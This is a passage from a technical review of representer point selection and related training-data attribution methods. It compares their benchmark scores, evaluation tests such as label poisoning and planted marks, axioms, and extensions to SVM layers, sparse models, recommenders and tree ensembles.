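| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

TracIn beat representer points on all four tasks. On the toxic comments, representer points were hardly better than random removal, which had a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.19. Influence functions did no better there, but the researchers computed them from only the last layer for the text networks.

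Representer points could have performed worse because of their weights, their similarity measure or both. The same paper also tests other combinations of weight and similarity measure, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. One alternative replaces each training example's weight with a total built up during training. Each time the optimiser uses the example, the method adds the example's current error, multiplied by the step size and divided by the batch size, to that total. Tsai and colleagues call the results *tracking representers*.

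Suppose one example has an error of 0.5 the first ten times it appears in training and 0.01 the next 20 times, while another has an error of 0.1 all 30 times. The second example is ten times as important as the first when measured by final error, but the first is more important when measured by the sum of errors, which is 5.2 for the first and 3.0 for the second. Tracking therefore captures the importance of examples that the network learned from early and now fits well, which get very little weight under the ordinary method.

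The other alternative replaces the last-layer features with the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its parameters, so the similarity also depends on earlier layers. The next table shows each combination of weight and similarity.

| Weight | Similarity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From refitting | Last layer | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
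| From refitting | Whole network | 1.88 | 2.27 | not tested | not tested |
| Tracked | Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tracked | Whole network | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

The first row is ordinary representer point selection. Changing only its weights improved the score on every task, and this change accounted for more than half of the total gain on the two text tasks. With tracked weights and the last layer, representer points nearly matched TracIn on AG News (2.14 against 2.18). Much of the original method's poor result on text therefore came from its weights rather than its use of the last layer.

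The effect of the similarity measure depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, changing only the similarity helped about as much as changing only the weights, and changing both helped most. On MNIST, changing only the similarity made the score worse, and changing it hardly mattered once the weights were tracked. The evidence against the last layer comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and Toxicity, where the intervals for the two versions with tracked weights do not overlap. The intervals do overlap on MNIST and AG News.

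Tsai and colleagues also tried weights computed from the original network's errors on the labels, using the whole network to measure similarity. These scored 2.41 on MNIST and 2.81 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.88 and 2.27 for the weights from refitting. The researchers describe the two sets of results as similar, although the confidence intervals on CIFAR-10 don't overlap. Someone who has only the finished network can't track its errors during training, but can still compute weights from its errors on the labels, without refitting.

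In this test, the researchers refitted with only one penalty ($\lambda = 0.01$ in the notation used here), and a different one might have changed the ranking and the score. Results from removing 10 per cent of the data are also weak evidence about the three or four examples that a person would see in an explanation.

A further problem is that, with two classes and non-negative features, nearly all the training examples with negative representer values for a prediction belong to the other class. Removing 1,200 of them would take away a fifth of that class, which makes the retrained network favour the test input's class however similar the removed examples are to the input. For a model with uninformative features, this would raise the logit by $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22, which is small compared with the 2.51 on MNIST but more than half of the 0.37 on Toxicity. The paper's random baseline doesn't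 correct for this, because random removal takes examples from both classes. A stricter baseline would remove the highest-loss examples of the other class, which would show what similarity adds.

### Do the top examples belong to the right class?

An explanation that justifies the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog will convince few people. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) based two tests on this idea in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. In the *identical class test*, the top-ranked training example must have the class that the model predicted. For the *identical subclass test*, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell the large classes apart. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the test input. For example, if one large class contains cats and frogs, the top-ranked example for a cat must be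 another cat.

They added a third test, which compares the rankings from a trained network and a randomly initialised one. If the rankings are nearly the same, they can't reflect what the network learned. They used two datasets each of images, text and tabular data, with logistic regression and deep networks, and repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The table gives the average success rates for some of the 14 measures.

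| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass | Trained versus random network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer, inner product | 0.579 | 0.284 | failed |
| Last layer, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 | passed |
| Loss gradients, inner product | 0.701 | 0.403 | passed |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | passed |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 | passed |

None of these measures is exactly a representer value. The last-layer inner product is a representer value without its importance weight. Hanawa and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the inner product of loss gradients. For a linear model with two classes, this product ranks training examples in the same order as label-based representer values. With more classes the two differ, because the gradient product adds up the errors on all classes. A training example can then score highly only because the model confused it with the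 same wrong class as the test input.

Both inner products did much worse than the corresponding cosines. On CIFAR-10, influence functions and the inner product of loss gradients repeatedly selected the few training examples with extremely long vectors, whatever their class. The same weakness causes the same representer points to recur for different predictions. Vector length may also explain why the last-layer inner product failed the third test, since a bright picture could have a long feature vector even in an untrained network. Representer values might pass that test because their weights depend on the trained network, but the study didn't include them.

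The identical class test is too easy for representer values with label-based weights and non-negative features, because the sign rule allows only examples of the predicted class to be excitatory for it. A method that always picked a random example of that class would also get a perfect score. Sui and colleagues got identical explanations for two film reviews, and both would pass the test because all three training reviews in the list had the label "favourable".

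The sign rule also helps in the subclass test, though less. If ten classes form two groups of five, a random choice from the right group succeeds one time in five, compared with one in ten for a random choice from all the classes. To do better, a method has to use similarities within the group.

Sui and colleagues printed explanations for three randomly chosen test cases in each of their text and credit tasks, which allow a rough check of whether RPS-LJE, their variant of the method, chooses training examples from the same class as the test case. All nine training reviews it chose had the same label as the review being explained, compared with seven of nine for influence functions. For the credit applicants, RPS-LJE matched the label in all nine cases and influence functions in five. The original method also matched the label in all nine cases on the reviews, though it repeated some of its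 choices.

### Poisoned labels and planted marks

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) ran representer points themselves through both class tests and two others. DualView, the first version of DualXDA, replaces the final layer with a support vector machine. The researchers used a small network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

The *label poisoning* test changed some training labels at random and ranked the training examples by the total size of their scores over all the test images. A ranking gets 1 if all the wrong labels come first, and random order gets 0.5. The other test put the same artificial mark on some training images of one class, so that the network could learn to associate the mark with that class. It then added the mark to test images from other classes and kept those that the network assigned to the marked class. The top-ranked training example for each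 of these images should have the mark.

| Data | Method | Class | Subclass | Poisoned labels | Planted mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Representer points | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | DualView | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| MNIST | Influence functions | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | Output gradients | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | Representer points | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
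| CIFAR-10 | DualView | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output gradients (approximate) | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 | 0.500 |

"Output gradients" is the inner product of the gradients of two logits, divided by the length of the training example's gradient. The influence functions used only the last layer.

Representer points failed the class test for 24 to 39 per cent of the images and found wrong labels no better than chance. These two scores are surprising, because with weights based on labels, representer points should have passed the class test every time and found wrong labels about as well as the training loss does. The most likely explanation is that Yolcu and colleagues refitted the layer to reproduce the network's predictions, so the weights weren't based on labels. A picture of a frog could then have a large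 positive weight for "cat" if the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.45. Yolcu and colleagues don't say in the main text what they refitted the layer to, and the formula they give there for representer values uses the explained class in place of each example's label.

The highest achievable class score also seems to be below 1. DualView's weights follow the same sign rule, so it should pass every time if the features are non-negative, but it scored 0.979 and 0.868, as did the output gradients. Perhaps the program compared the top example with the test image's true class, in which case no method could score much above the network's accuracy. Whether or not that is the reason, representer points scored well below this maximum.

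Ranking badly fitted examples highly helps a method in the poisoning test and hurts it in the class tests. On MNIST, influence functions were almost perfect at finding wrong labels but no better than random in both class tests. The output gradients did the opposite, ranking nearly all the wrong labels at the bottom, so reversing their list would have scored 0.970. A ranking that scores low on the poisoning test may therefore still contain information about wrong labels.

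Representer points had their best results in the tests with the planted mark, but these results are weaker than they look. About 3 per cent of the training images had the mark, all in the same one of the ten classes, so choosing at random within that class would succeed about 30 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, only 72 test images qualified. Representer points succeeded on 43 of them, the output gradients on 36 and DualView on 31.

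All the qualifying images were also assigned to the same class. If a method gives every image in a class the same top example, it scores 1 when that example has the mark and 0 when it doesn't. Representer points' perfect score on MNIST may therefore come from a single training image, and the zeros for influence functions may have a similar cause. Counting how many different training images ranked first would show whether this happened.

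Yolcu and colleagues conclude that only DualView performed competently in every test. Its scores are the most even, but the comparison depends on how the researchers set up the other methods. Representer points might have scored very differently with label-based weights.

The study also provides newer speed measurements. On CIFAR-10, representer points took 65 seconds to prepare and then 0.003 seconds per test image, nearly the same time per image as DualView. Influence functions took 785 seconds per image, even when limited to the last layer. However, the researchers approximated the inverse Hessian separately for each image. Their reported memory use implies only about 100 features, so they could have inverted the exact Hessian once instead, as Garima and colleagues did for a similar final layer.

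### Newer tests and the people who use explanations

More recent tests often evaluate a whole set of examples instead of a ranking. In 2026, Tailor and colleagues tested their own method in three ways. They removed the top-ranked subset to see whether the prediction changed, tried to recover a set of poisoned examples planted in a controlled attack, and retrained a network on only the selected examples to see how much accuracy it kept. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* uses representer points as a baseline for a task similar to the last one.

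A method suited to these tasks may do badly at finding wrong labels. Tailor and colleagues credit examples that reduce the model's uncertainty about an input, and their score doesn't use the training labels directly. They consider it an advantage that the score ignores label noise, but the purpose of the 2018 test was to find that noise. Representer points with label-based weights would probably have trouble with a set of near-duplicates or with examples that the network fits well.

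None of the evaluations described here measured whether people make better decisions with the explanations. The 2018 and 2021 tests simulated users who recognised and corrected every wrong label they saw. Hanawa and colleagues justify their class tests by arguing that people will ignore a model whose explanations look illogical, but they tested only the models. Tsai and colleagues note that evaluations with real users are costly, and derive their methods from axioms instead.

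The closest evidence is a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, which Hanawa and colleagues cite. People had more confidence in a prediction when they saw similar cases than when they saw which features had contributed to it. But greater confidence is harmful if the prediction is wrong. An experiment could show people correct and incorrect predictions, some with representer points and some with random training examples of the predicted class, and count how often they accept the incorrect predictions in each group.

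## Which other models and similarity measures admit the same decomposition?

Tsai and colleagues treat representer points as one case of a general form, which let them test many combinations of weights and similarity measures. In a *generalised representer*, each training example's score is a weight that doesn't depend on the test input, multiplied by a kernel that compares the example with the test input. Influence functions fit this form, and TracIn nearly does. Theorem 3.1 depends on a particular penalty and a final linear layer, and other researchers have found ways to replace both. DualXDA keeps the penalty and the linear layer but changes the loss, so that most training examples get a weight of zero.

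### Six axioms

The general form comes from axioms, which are properties that an explanation should have. For a model $f$ with one output, $\phi(i \to x)$ is the score that an explanation gives training example $i$ for an input $x$, which may itself be a training example.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The scores for an input add up to the model's output. | $\sum_i \phi(i \to x) = f(x)$ |
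| Self-explanation | An example that scores zero for itself scores zero for every input. | $\phi(i \to i) = 0 \Rightarrow \phi(i \to x) = 0$ |
| Symmetric zero | If $i$ scores zero for $j$, then $j$ scores zero for $i$, provided neither scores zero for itself. | $\phi(i \to j) = 0 \Rightarrow \phi(j \to i) = 0$ |
| Symmetric cycle | Multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same result in both directions. | $\phi(1 \to 2)\,\phi(2 \to 3)\,\phi(3 \to 1) = \phi(3 \to 2)\,\phi(2 \to 1)\,\phi(1 \to 3)$, and so on for other loops |
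| Continuity | A tiny change in the test input changes the scores only slightly. | $\phi(i \to x') \to \phi(i \to x)$ as $x' \to x$ |
| Irreducibility | The table of scores within any group of training examples has a non-negative determinant. | $\det\,[\phi(a \to b)] \ge 0$ |

According to Theorem 7 of the paper, an explanation satisfies every axiom except efficiency if and only if

$$\phi(i \to x) = \alpha_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

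for some weights $\alpha_i$ and some continuous kernel $K$.

The symmetric cycle axiom is the main restriction on which scores can be decomposed into weights and a kernel. It requires the product of the scores around a loop of training examples to be the same in both directions. A kernel gives the same similarity in both directions, so any difference between two examples' scores for each other must come from their weights. If $\phi(1 \to 2) = 6$ and $\phi(2 \to 1) = 2$, the first weight must be three times the second. If $\phi(2 \to 3) = 4$ and $\phi(3 \to 2) = 2$, the second weight must be twice the third. The first must then be six times the third, which fits $\phi(1 \to 3) = 6$ and $\phi(3 \to 1) = 1$. The products around the loop are both 24, and weights of 6, 2 and 1 reproduce all six scores. If $\phi(3 \to 1)$ were 2, the products would be 48 and 24, and no set of weights would fit.

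Efficiency is the axiom a user is most likely to care about, since without it the scores aren't shares of the prediction. Self-explanation is also intuitive. Tsai and colleagues include continuity and irreducibility mainly because together they ensure that $K$ is a valid kernel. But a user would probably want continuity anyway, since two almost identical photographs should get almost identical explanations.

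The two symmetry axioms are harder to justify. For example, a model could predict the average label of the two training examples nearest to the input. If the training examples lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the model uses those at 3 and 1 for an input at 3, and those at 1 and 0 for an input at 1. The obvious explanation credits each example used with half its label. This fully accounts for the prediction and satisfies efficiency, but it violates the symmetric zero axiom, because the example at 1 affects the prediction at 3 while the example at 3 does not affect the prediction at 1.

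The irreducibility axiom, as printed, is too strict. Applied to a single example, it requires that example's score for itself to be non-negative. In the three-example model with an L2 penalty, the example $(0,1)$ has a weight of −0.75 and contributes −0.75 to its own prediction, so ordinary representer points violate the axiom. The theorem is therefore correct only for non-negative weights. To allow negative weights, it would be enough to require that the determinant, if nonzero, have the same sign as the product of the examples' scores for themselves.

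The theorem also doesn't determine a particular method, since arbitrary positive weights multiplied by a kernel unrelated to the model satisfy all five axioms. Only efficiency connects the scores to the model, and it holds exactly only if the model's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. For other models, Tsai and colleagues use the closest such sum. The user still has to choose the weights and the kernel.

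### Ways to compute the weights

The *surrogate derivative* generalises the 2018 refitting procedure. It fits a new model to the original model's outputs, with a penalty on the size of the function. The new model is a weighted sum of similarities under the chosen kernel. After fitting, its weights are the negative derivatives of the imitation loss, divided by $2\lambda n$. With last-layer features as the kernel, this is ordinary representer point selection. Other kernels remove the restriction to the last layer, but the method still explains an imitation of the original model, and the result still depends on the penalty. Fitting the imitation can also take too much computation. Tsai and colleagues didn't attempt it for their text networks with a kernel covering all the parameters.

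The *target derivative* avoids the fitting by using the negative derivative of the original loss at the original model's output, $-\partial L(f(x_i), y_i)/\partial f(x_i)$, which for softmax is the label minus the probability. These weights need no penalty, but the scores no longer add up to the output. Tsai and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that the imitation's outputs are close to the original's and that a large network's outputs are close to the labels. But the weights are these errors, and two small errors can differ greatly in proportion. If a network fitted every label perfectly, all its target derivatives would be zero even though its outputs were not.

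*Tracking* adds up each example's errors over the course of training. Its justification doesn't need a penalty or a stationary point. If the features are fixed, each gradient step on example $i$ adds a multiple of $K(x_i, \cdot)$ to the function being learned. After $T$ steps, the output is exactly

$$f^{(T)}(x) = f^{(0)}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(T)} K(x_i, x)$$

where $f^{(0)}$ is the function before training and $\alpha_i^{(T)}$ is the total of the multiples for example $i$. The decomposition therefore holds even if training stops early, apart from the part of the output that was there at the start.

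However, tracked weights can keep changing after the model has converged. The three-example model without a penalty settles where the errors times the features sum to zero, so further steps don't change the layer but still add to the tracked weights. Suppose training starts from zero and each step adds 0.1 times the current errors to the tracked weights. For the test input $(2,1)$, the prediction is 2.0 after both 100 and 200 steps.

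| Steps | Share of (1, 0) | Share of (0, 1) | Share of (1, 1) | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −4.4 | −4.2 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 200 | −11.1 | −7.6 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

The shares drift along the same direction in which weights can change without affecting any output. Once a network fits all its training examples, its errors are close to zero, so the drift slows. But if the network never fits some noisy labels, the ranking could depend on when its developers stopped training.

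In their experiments, Tsai and colleagues simplified tracking by recording the original network's errors on the labels. A real network's features change during training, so with this simplification the equation holds only approximately.

### Ways to measure similarity

The *neural tangent kernel* compares the gradients of the model's output with respect to all its parameters. The derivative of a logit with respect to its row of the final layer is the feature vector $f_t$, so this kernel equals the feature similarity plus a contribution from each earlier layer.

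The extra contributions can recover distinctions that the last layer loses. In the earlier comment classifier, an insult and a threat have a last-layer similarity of 1, the same as two insults. Suppose the final weight and the two weights that add the insult and threat units are all 1. The gradient with respect to these weights, in that order, is $(1, 1, 0)$ for an insult and $(1, 0, 1)$ for a threat. Two insults now have a similarity of 2, but an insult and a threat still have a similarity of 1.

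This feature vector is very long, with one entry for every parameter of the network. Gradients taken before training gave worse results than gradients taken after training on all four tasks (for example, 1.35 against 3.26 on CIFAR-10), although the confidence intervals overlapped on MNIST.

Influence functions use the same gradients with the inverse Hessian between them:

$$K_{\text{inf}}(x_i, x) = \nabla f(x_i)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f(x)$$

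Multiplying this kernel by the target derivative gives the influence of example $i$ on the model's output, so influence functions are generalised representers with no refitted layer. But $K_{\text{inf}}$ is a valid kernel only if the Hessian has no negative curvature; otherwise an input could have a negative similarity to itself. The Hessians of deep networks often have negative curvature, which a large enough damping term removes.

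TracIn fits the form at each checkpoint, where the score is the step size times the target derivative times that checkpoint's neural tangent kernel. The sum over checkpoints generally doesn't fit, because the kernel changes as the network trains. Suppose that two training examples have a similarity of 1 at one checkpoint and −1 at the next. If the first example has a weight of 1 both times, its total score for the second is $1 - 1 = 0$. If the second has weights of 1 and then 2, its total score for the first is $1 - 2 = -1$, which violates the symmetric zero axiom. Tsai and colleagues therefore call TracIn an extension of their framework that uses several kernels. TracIn beat ordinary representer points on all four of their tasks, so satisfying the axioms doesn't reliably indicate how useful an explanation will be.

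### DualXDA and sparse weights

A complete explanation is much shorter if the final layer is a support vector machine (SVM), because most training examples then have zero weight. DualView took this approach in 2024, and its developers have since extended it under a new name. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) calls the decomposition DualDA and adds XDA, which traces each score back to the pixels or words of the input. The journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

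DualDA keeps the network's features fixed and trains a new final layer on the training labels by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(0,\; 1 + \max_{j \neq y_i} z_{ij} - z_{i y_i}\Big)$$

The loss on an example is zero if the logit of its own class exceeds every other logit by at least 1, a distance called the *margin*. Otherwise, the loss is proportional to the shortfall. Yolcu and colleagues point out that the result is a representer point method with a different loss. In the original method's notation, $C$ is $1/(2\lambda n)$.

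An importance weight is proportional to the slope of the loss, and this loss has only two slopes. An example that exceeds the margin has zero weight. One that falls short of it has weight $C$ for its own class, $-C$ for the highest-scoring other class and zero for the rest, however large the shortfall. Only an example exactly on the margin can have a weight in between. The table compares these weights with the errors that determine the weights under softmax with two classes.

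| Lead of the example's own class | DualDA weight for that class | Remaining error under softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | $C$ | 0.35 |
| −2 | $C$ | 0.88 |

A badly misclassified example therefore gets no more weight than one that narrowly misses the margin, and which of them ranks higher depends on the similarity. This should make a few examples less likely to top every list, although those with long feature vectors keep their advantage. But the typical cats that the network fits best now have no weight, so they can't appear in any explanation.

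The user can control how many training examples get nonzero weight by setting $C$. If $C$ is small, the penalty keeps the layer's parameters so small that hardly any example reaches the margin, and nearly all of them get weight. If $C$ is large, the parameters grow until most examples clear the margin and get no weight. The representer values below are for a model with one output, three training examples of the positive class with features 1, 2 and 4, and a test input with feature 1.

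| $C$ | Layer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each value of $C$ ranks a different example first, so DualDA, like the original method, is sensitive to the penalty. The best setting also depends on the purpose. Yolcu and colleagues found that low sparsity worked better for finding planted marks, and high sparsity for choosing a small subset to retrain on. Some of their comparisons report DualDA with the best $C$ for each test, which makes it look better than it would in practice, because a user who doesn't know the right answer can't choose $C$ that way.

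Yolcu and colleagues also claim that a DualDA score equals an influence. According to their Theorem 3.1, the score is the rate at which the surrogate's output changes when the example's loss gets slightly less weight, unless the example lies exactly on the margin. The idea is sound because the loss is piecewise linear and has no curvature except where the pieces meet. Away from those points, the Hessian comes only from the penalty, so representer values and influence functions agree.

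But the condition has to cover the other examples as well. Suppose two positive training examples have features 1 and −0.5, and $C = 4$. The fitted layer is 1, which puts the first example exactly on the margin. For a test input with feature 1, the representer values are 3 and −2. If we scale down the second example's loss slightly, the layer stays at 1 because the first example's weight adjusts to compensate. The second example's influence is therefore zero, not −2. Trained SVMs usually have some examples on the margin, so the equality will often fail.

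XDA divides one representer value among the features. If the training example has features $(2, 1)$, the test input has $(3, 4)$ and the weight is 0.1, the value is $0.1 \times (6 + 4) = 1$, of which 0.6 belongs to the first feature and 0.4 to the second. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method for making heatmaps, then passes these amounts back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total approximately constant. XDA does this for both the test input and the training example, producing a heatmap for each, whereas the 2018 sensitivity maps covered only the test photograph.

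Yolcu and colleagues checked the maps on a handwritten "2". Three of its five top training examples had a similar upper arc, and the maps highlighted the arc for those three. When they erased the arc from the test image, scores fell by an average of about 67 per cent for these three examples and about 51 per cent for the other two. When they erased the base instead, scores fell by about 60 per cent for the three and about 70 per cent for the other two. These changes agree with the maps, but the differences are modest and come from one test image.

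DualXDA thus produces shorter explanations and covers both images, but it still compares examples only by last-layer similarity and still explains a surrogate. Yolcu and colleagues justify the surrogate with theoretical results showing that gradient descent on the original loss approaches an SVM under certain conditions. These results make a close match plausible but not certain. Because the new layer learns from the labels rather than the original network's outputs, a user should check how often the two models' predictions differ.

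### Sparse and low-rank models

The original derivation works because the derivative of an L2 penalty is proportional to the layer's weights. It doesn't work for an *L1 penalty*, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because that derivative gives only the sign of each nonzero weight. L1 penalties are common for models with more features than training examples because they set most of the weights to exactly zero. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* uses a different kernel to obtain a decomposition for these models.

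Take a linear model with weights $w$ and penalty $\lambda \sum_k |w_k|$. For each nonzero weight, the condition at the minimum is

$$\operatorname{sign}(w_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, x_{ik}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of training example $i$. Multiplying both sides by $|w_k|$ turns the sign back into the weight. The prediction is then

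$$z(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \sum_k |w_k|\, x_{ik}\, x_{tk}$$

The inner sum is a kernel that counts each feature in proportion to the size of its weight and leaves out the features the model dropped.

In the three-example model, using half the squared error as the loss and an L1 penalty with $\lambda n = 1$ gives fitted weights of $(0.5, 0)$, so the model ignores the second feature. The errors, and hence the importance weights, are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. For the test input $(2, 1)$, the representer values are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the prediction of 1. The example $(0, 1)$ has the largest importance weight in magnitude but contributes nothing to any prediction, because only its second feature is nonzero. With the ordinary inner product, its representer value would have been −1.

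The drawback is that the kernel contains the trained weights. Under an L2 penalty, the training examples and their errors are enough to reconstruct the layer. Here they determine only the signs of the weights, and the sizes have to come from the trained model. The examples therefore account for less of the model, although the sum is still exact.

The paper tests the method on L1-penalised logistic regression, including a newsgroup classifier with about 20,000 posts and 1.36 million features. When the researchers removed the 1 to 5 per cent of training examples with the most positive scores and retrained, the output fell by an average of 3.7, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary L2 formula and 2.6 for influence functions. The method's scores were more than 25 times faster to compute than influence functions. The L2 formula was at a disadvantage because it doesn't give a valid decomposition of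 an L1 model.

Recommender systems often use a different penalty. Their training data is a large table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of the entries are missing. Penalizing the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values, encourages a *low-rank* table, which a few numbers per user and per item can describe. These numbers are the user's and the item's *embeddings*, and the inner product of the two embeddings is the predicted rating.

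The derivative of the nuclear norm loses the singular values in the same way that the L1 derivative loses the sizes of the weights. One can restore them by multiplying from the left or from the right, which produces two exact decompositions of the same predicted rating:

- The *user-based* sum runs over other users' ratings of the same item and measures how similar those users are to this one.
- The *item-based* sum runs over the same user's ratings of other items and measures how similar those items are to this one.

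If the model predicts that Anna will like a film, she can see either the people with similar tastes who rated it or the similar films she has rated. Both explanations are easy to understand, and neither is more correct than the other. The paper combines them into a single ranking, whose scores add up to twice the predicted rating.

The weights still depend on the remaining errors. With squared error, if Anna gave five stars to two equally similar films and the model predicts 4.9 for one and 4.5 for the other, the second gets five times as much credit. The films that best fit her known taste may hardly appear in the explanation, which could puzzle someone who expects to see her favourites.

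Most recommender systems of this kind learn the two sets of embeddings directly, without a nuclear-norm penalty. The paper assumes that limiting the number of embedding entries acts like a penalty and applies the same formula without its constant, so the scores need not add up to the rating. If training penalised the squared size of the user embeddings, the original theorem would be enough for the item-based sum, because each user's embedding is a linear layer when the item embeddings are held fixed.

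The same formula applies to *two-tower* models, in which separate neural networks compute the two embeddings. It treats both networks as fixed, just as the decomposition for a classifier's last layer treats the earlier layers as fixed. On Amazon reviews of video games, with ratings scaled to between −1 and 1, deleting the ratings with the most positive scores lowered the predictions of an ordinary factorisation model by 0.18. Deleting ratings chosen by a fast version of influence functions lowered them by 0.12, and deleting random ratings by the same user or of the same item lowered them by 0.07.

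### Tree ensembles

A *decision tree* sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a *leaf*, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds or averages the numbers from many trees. It has no final linear layer, and because its output moves in jumps, there are no useful gradients. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, get around this by using the leaves as the features. They define three feature maps:

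- *LeafPath* has one entry for every leaf in the ensemble, which is 1 if the example reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.
- *TreeOutput* has one entry per tree, the value of the leaf that the example reaches.
- *LeafOutput* is LeafPath with each 1 replaced by the value of the leaf.

Suppose an example reaches leaves with values 5 and 3.8 in a two-tree ensemble, so the output is 8.8. Another example reaches the same leaf in the first tree but a leaf with value 3 in the second. Their LeafPath similarity is 1 because they share one leaf. Their LeafOutput similarity is $5 \times 5 = 25$. Their TreeOutput similarity is $25 + 3.8 \times 3 = 36.4$ because TreeOutput also counts different leaves with similar values as alike.

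With each map, some set of weights reproduces the ensemble's output exactly. The weights are the leaf values for LeafPath and all 1 for the other two maps. But these weights don't attribute the output to training examples, so TREX trains a surrogate on the features to predict the ensemble's predicted labels. The surrogate is either a logistic regression with an L2 penalty or an SVM. The score of training example $i$ is $\alpha_i\, \hat{y}_i\, k(x_i, x_t)$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is its predicted label, 1 or −1, and $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and a constant $C$. As in DualXDA, the SVM sets $\alpha_i$ to zero for many examples.

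Using predicted labels as targets discards the ensemble's confidence, since examples with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both get the target 1. Brophy and Lowd compensate by choosing the $C$ whose surrogate correlates best with the ensemble's predictions on a tenth of the training data.

They tested TREX on four datasets about customer retention, employee access, personal income and a census, with between 7,000 and 300,000 examples each. They report that the surrogates closely matched the ensembles, that the weights identified noisy training examples better than the previous best method, and that TREX was orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives. It also helped explain errors caused by differences between the training and test populations. They argue that tree ensembles are worth explaining because they are more accurate, but on the customer data the ensemble's accuracy was 81.3 per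 cent, compared with 80.6 per cent for plain logistic regression. For such a small gain, it might be better to use logistic regression, which needs no surrogate to compute representer values if it has an L2 penalty.

TREX removes the need for gradients but treats the trees as fixed, just as the original method treats a network's features as fixed. The training examples also determined the trees' splits, but a TREX score doesn't include that influence. The sign rule also carries over. LeafPath and LeafOutput similarities can't be negative, so only training examples with the same predicted label can support a prediction.

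TREX also violates the continuity axiom. If a tree splits on whether income is above 30,000, a change from 29,999 to 30,001 can move a person to a different leaf and abruptly change which training examples count as similar. The prediction can jump at the same point, so a continuous explanation of a tree ensemble would misrepresent the model.
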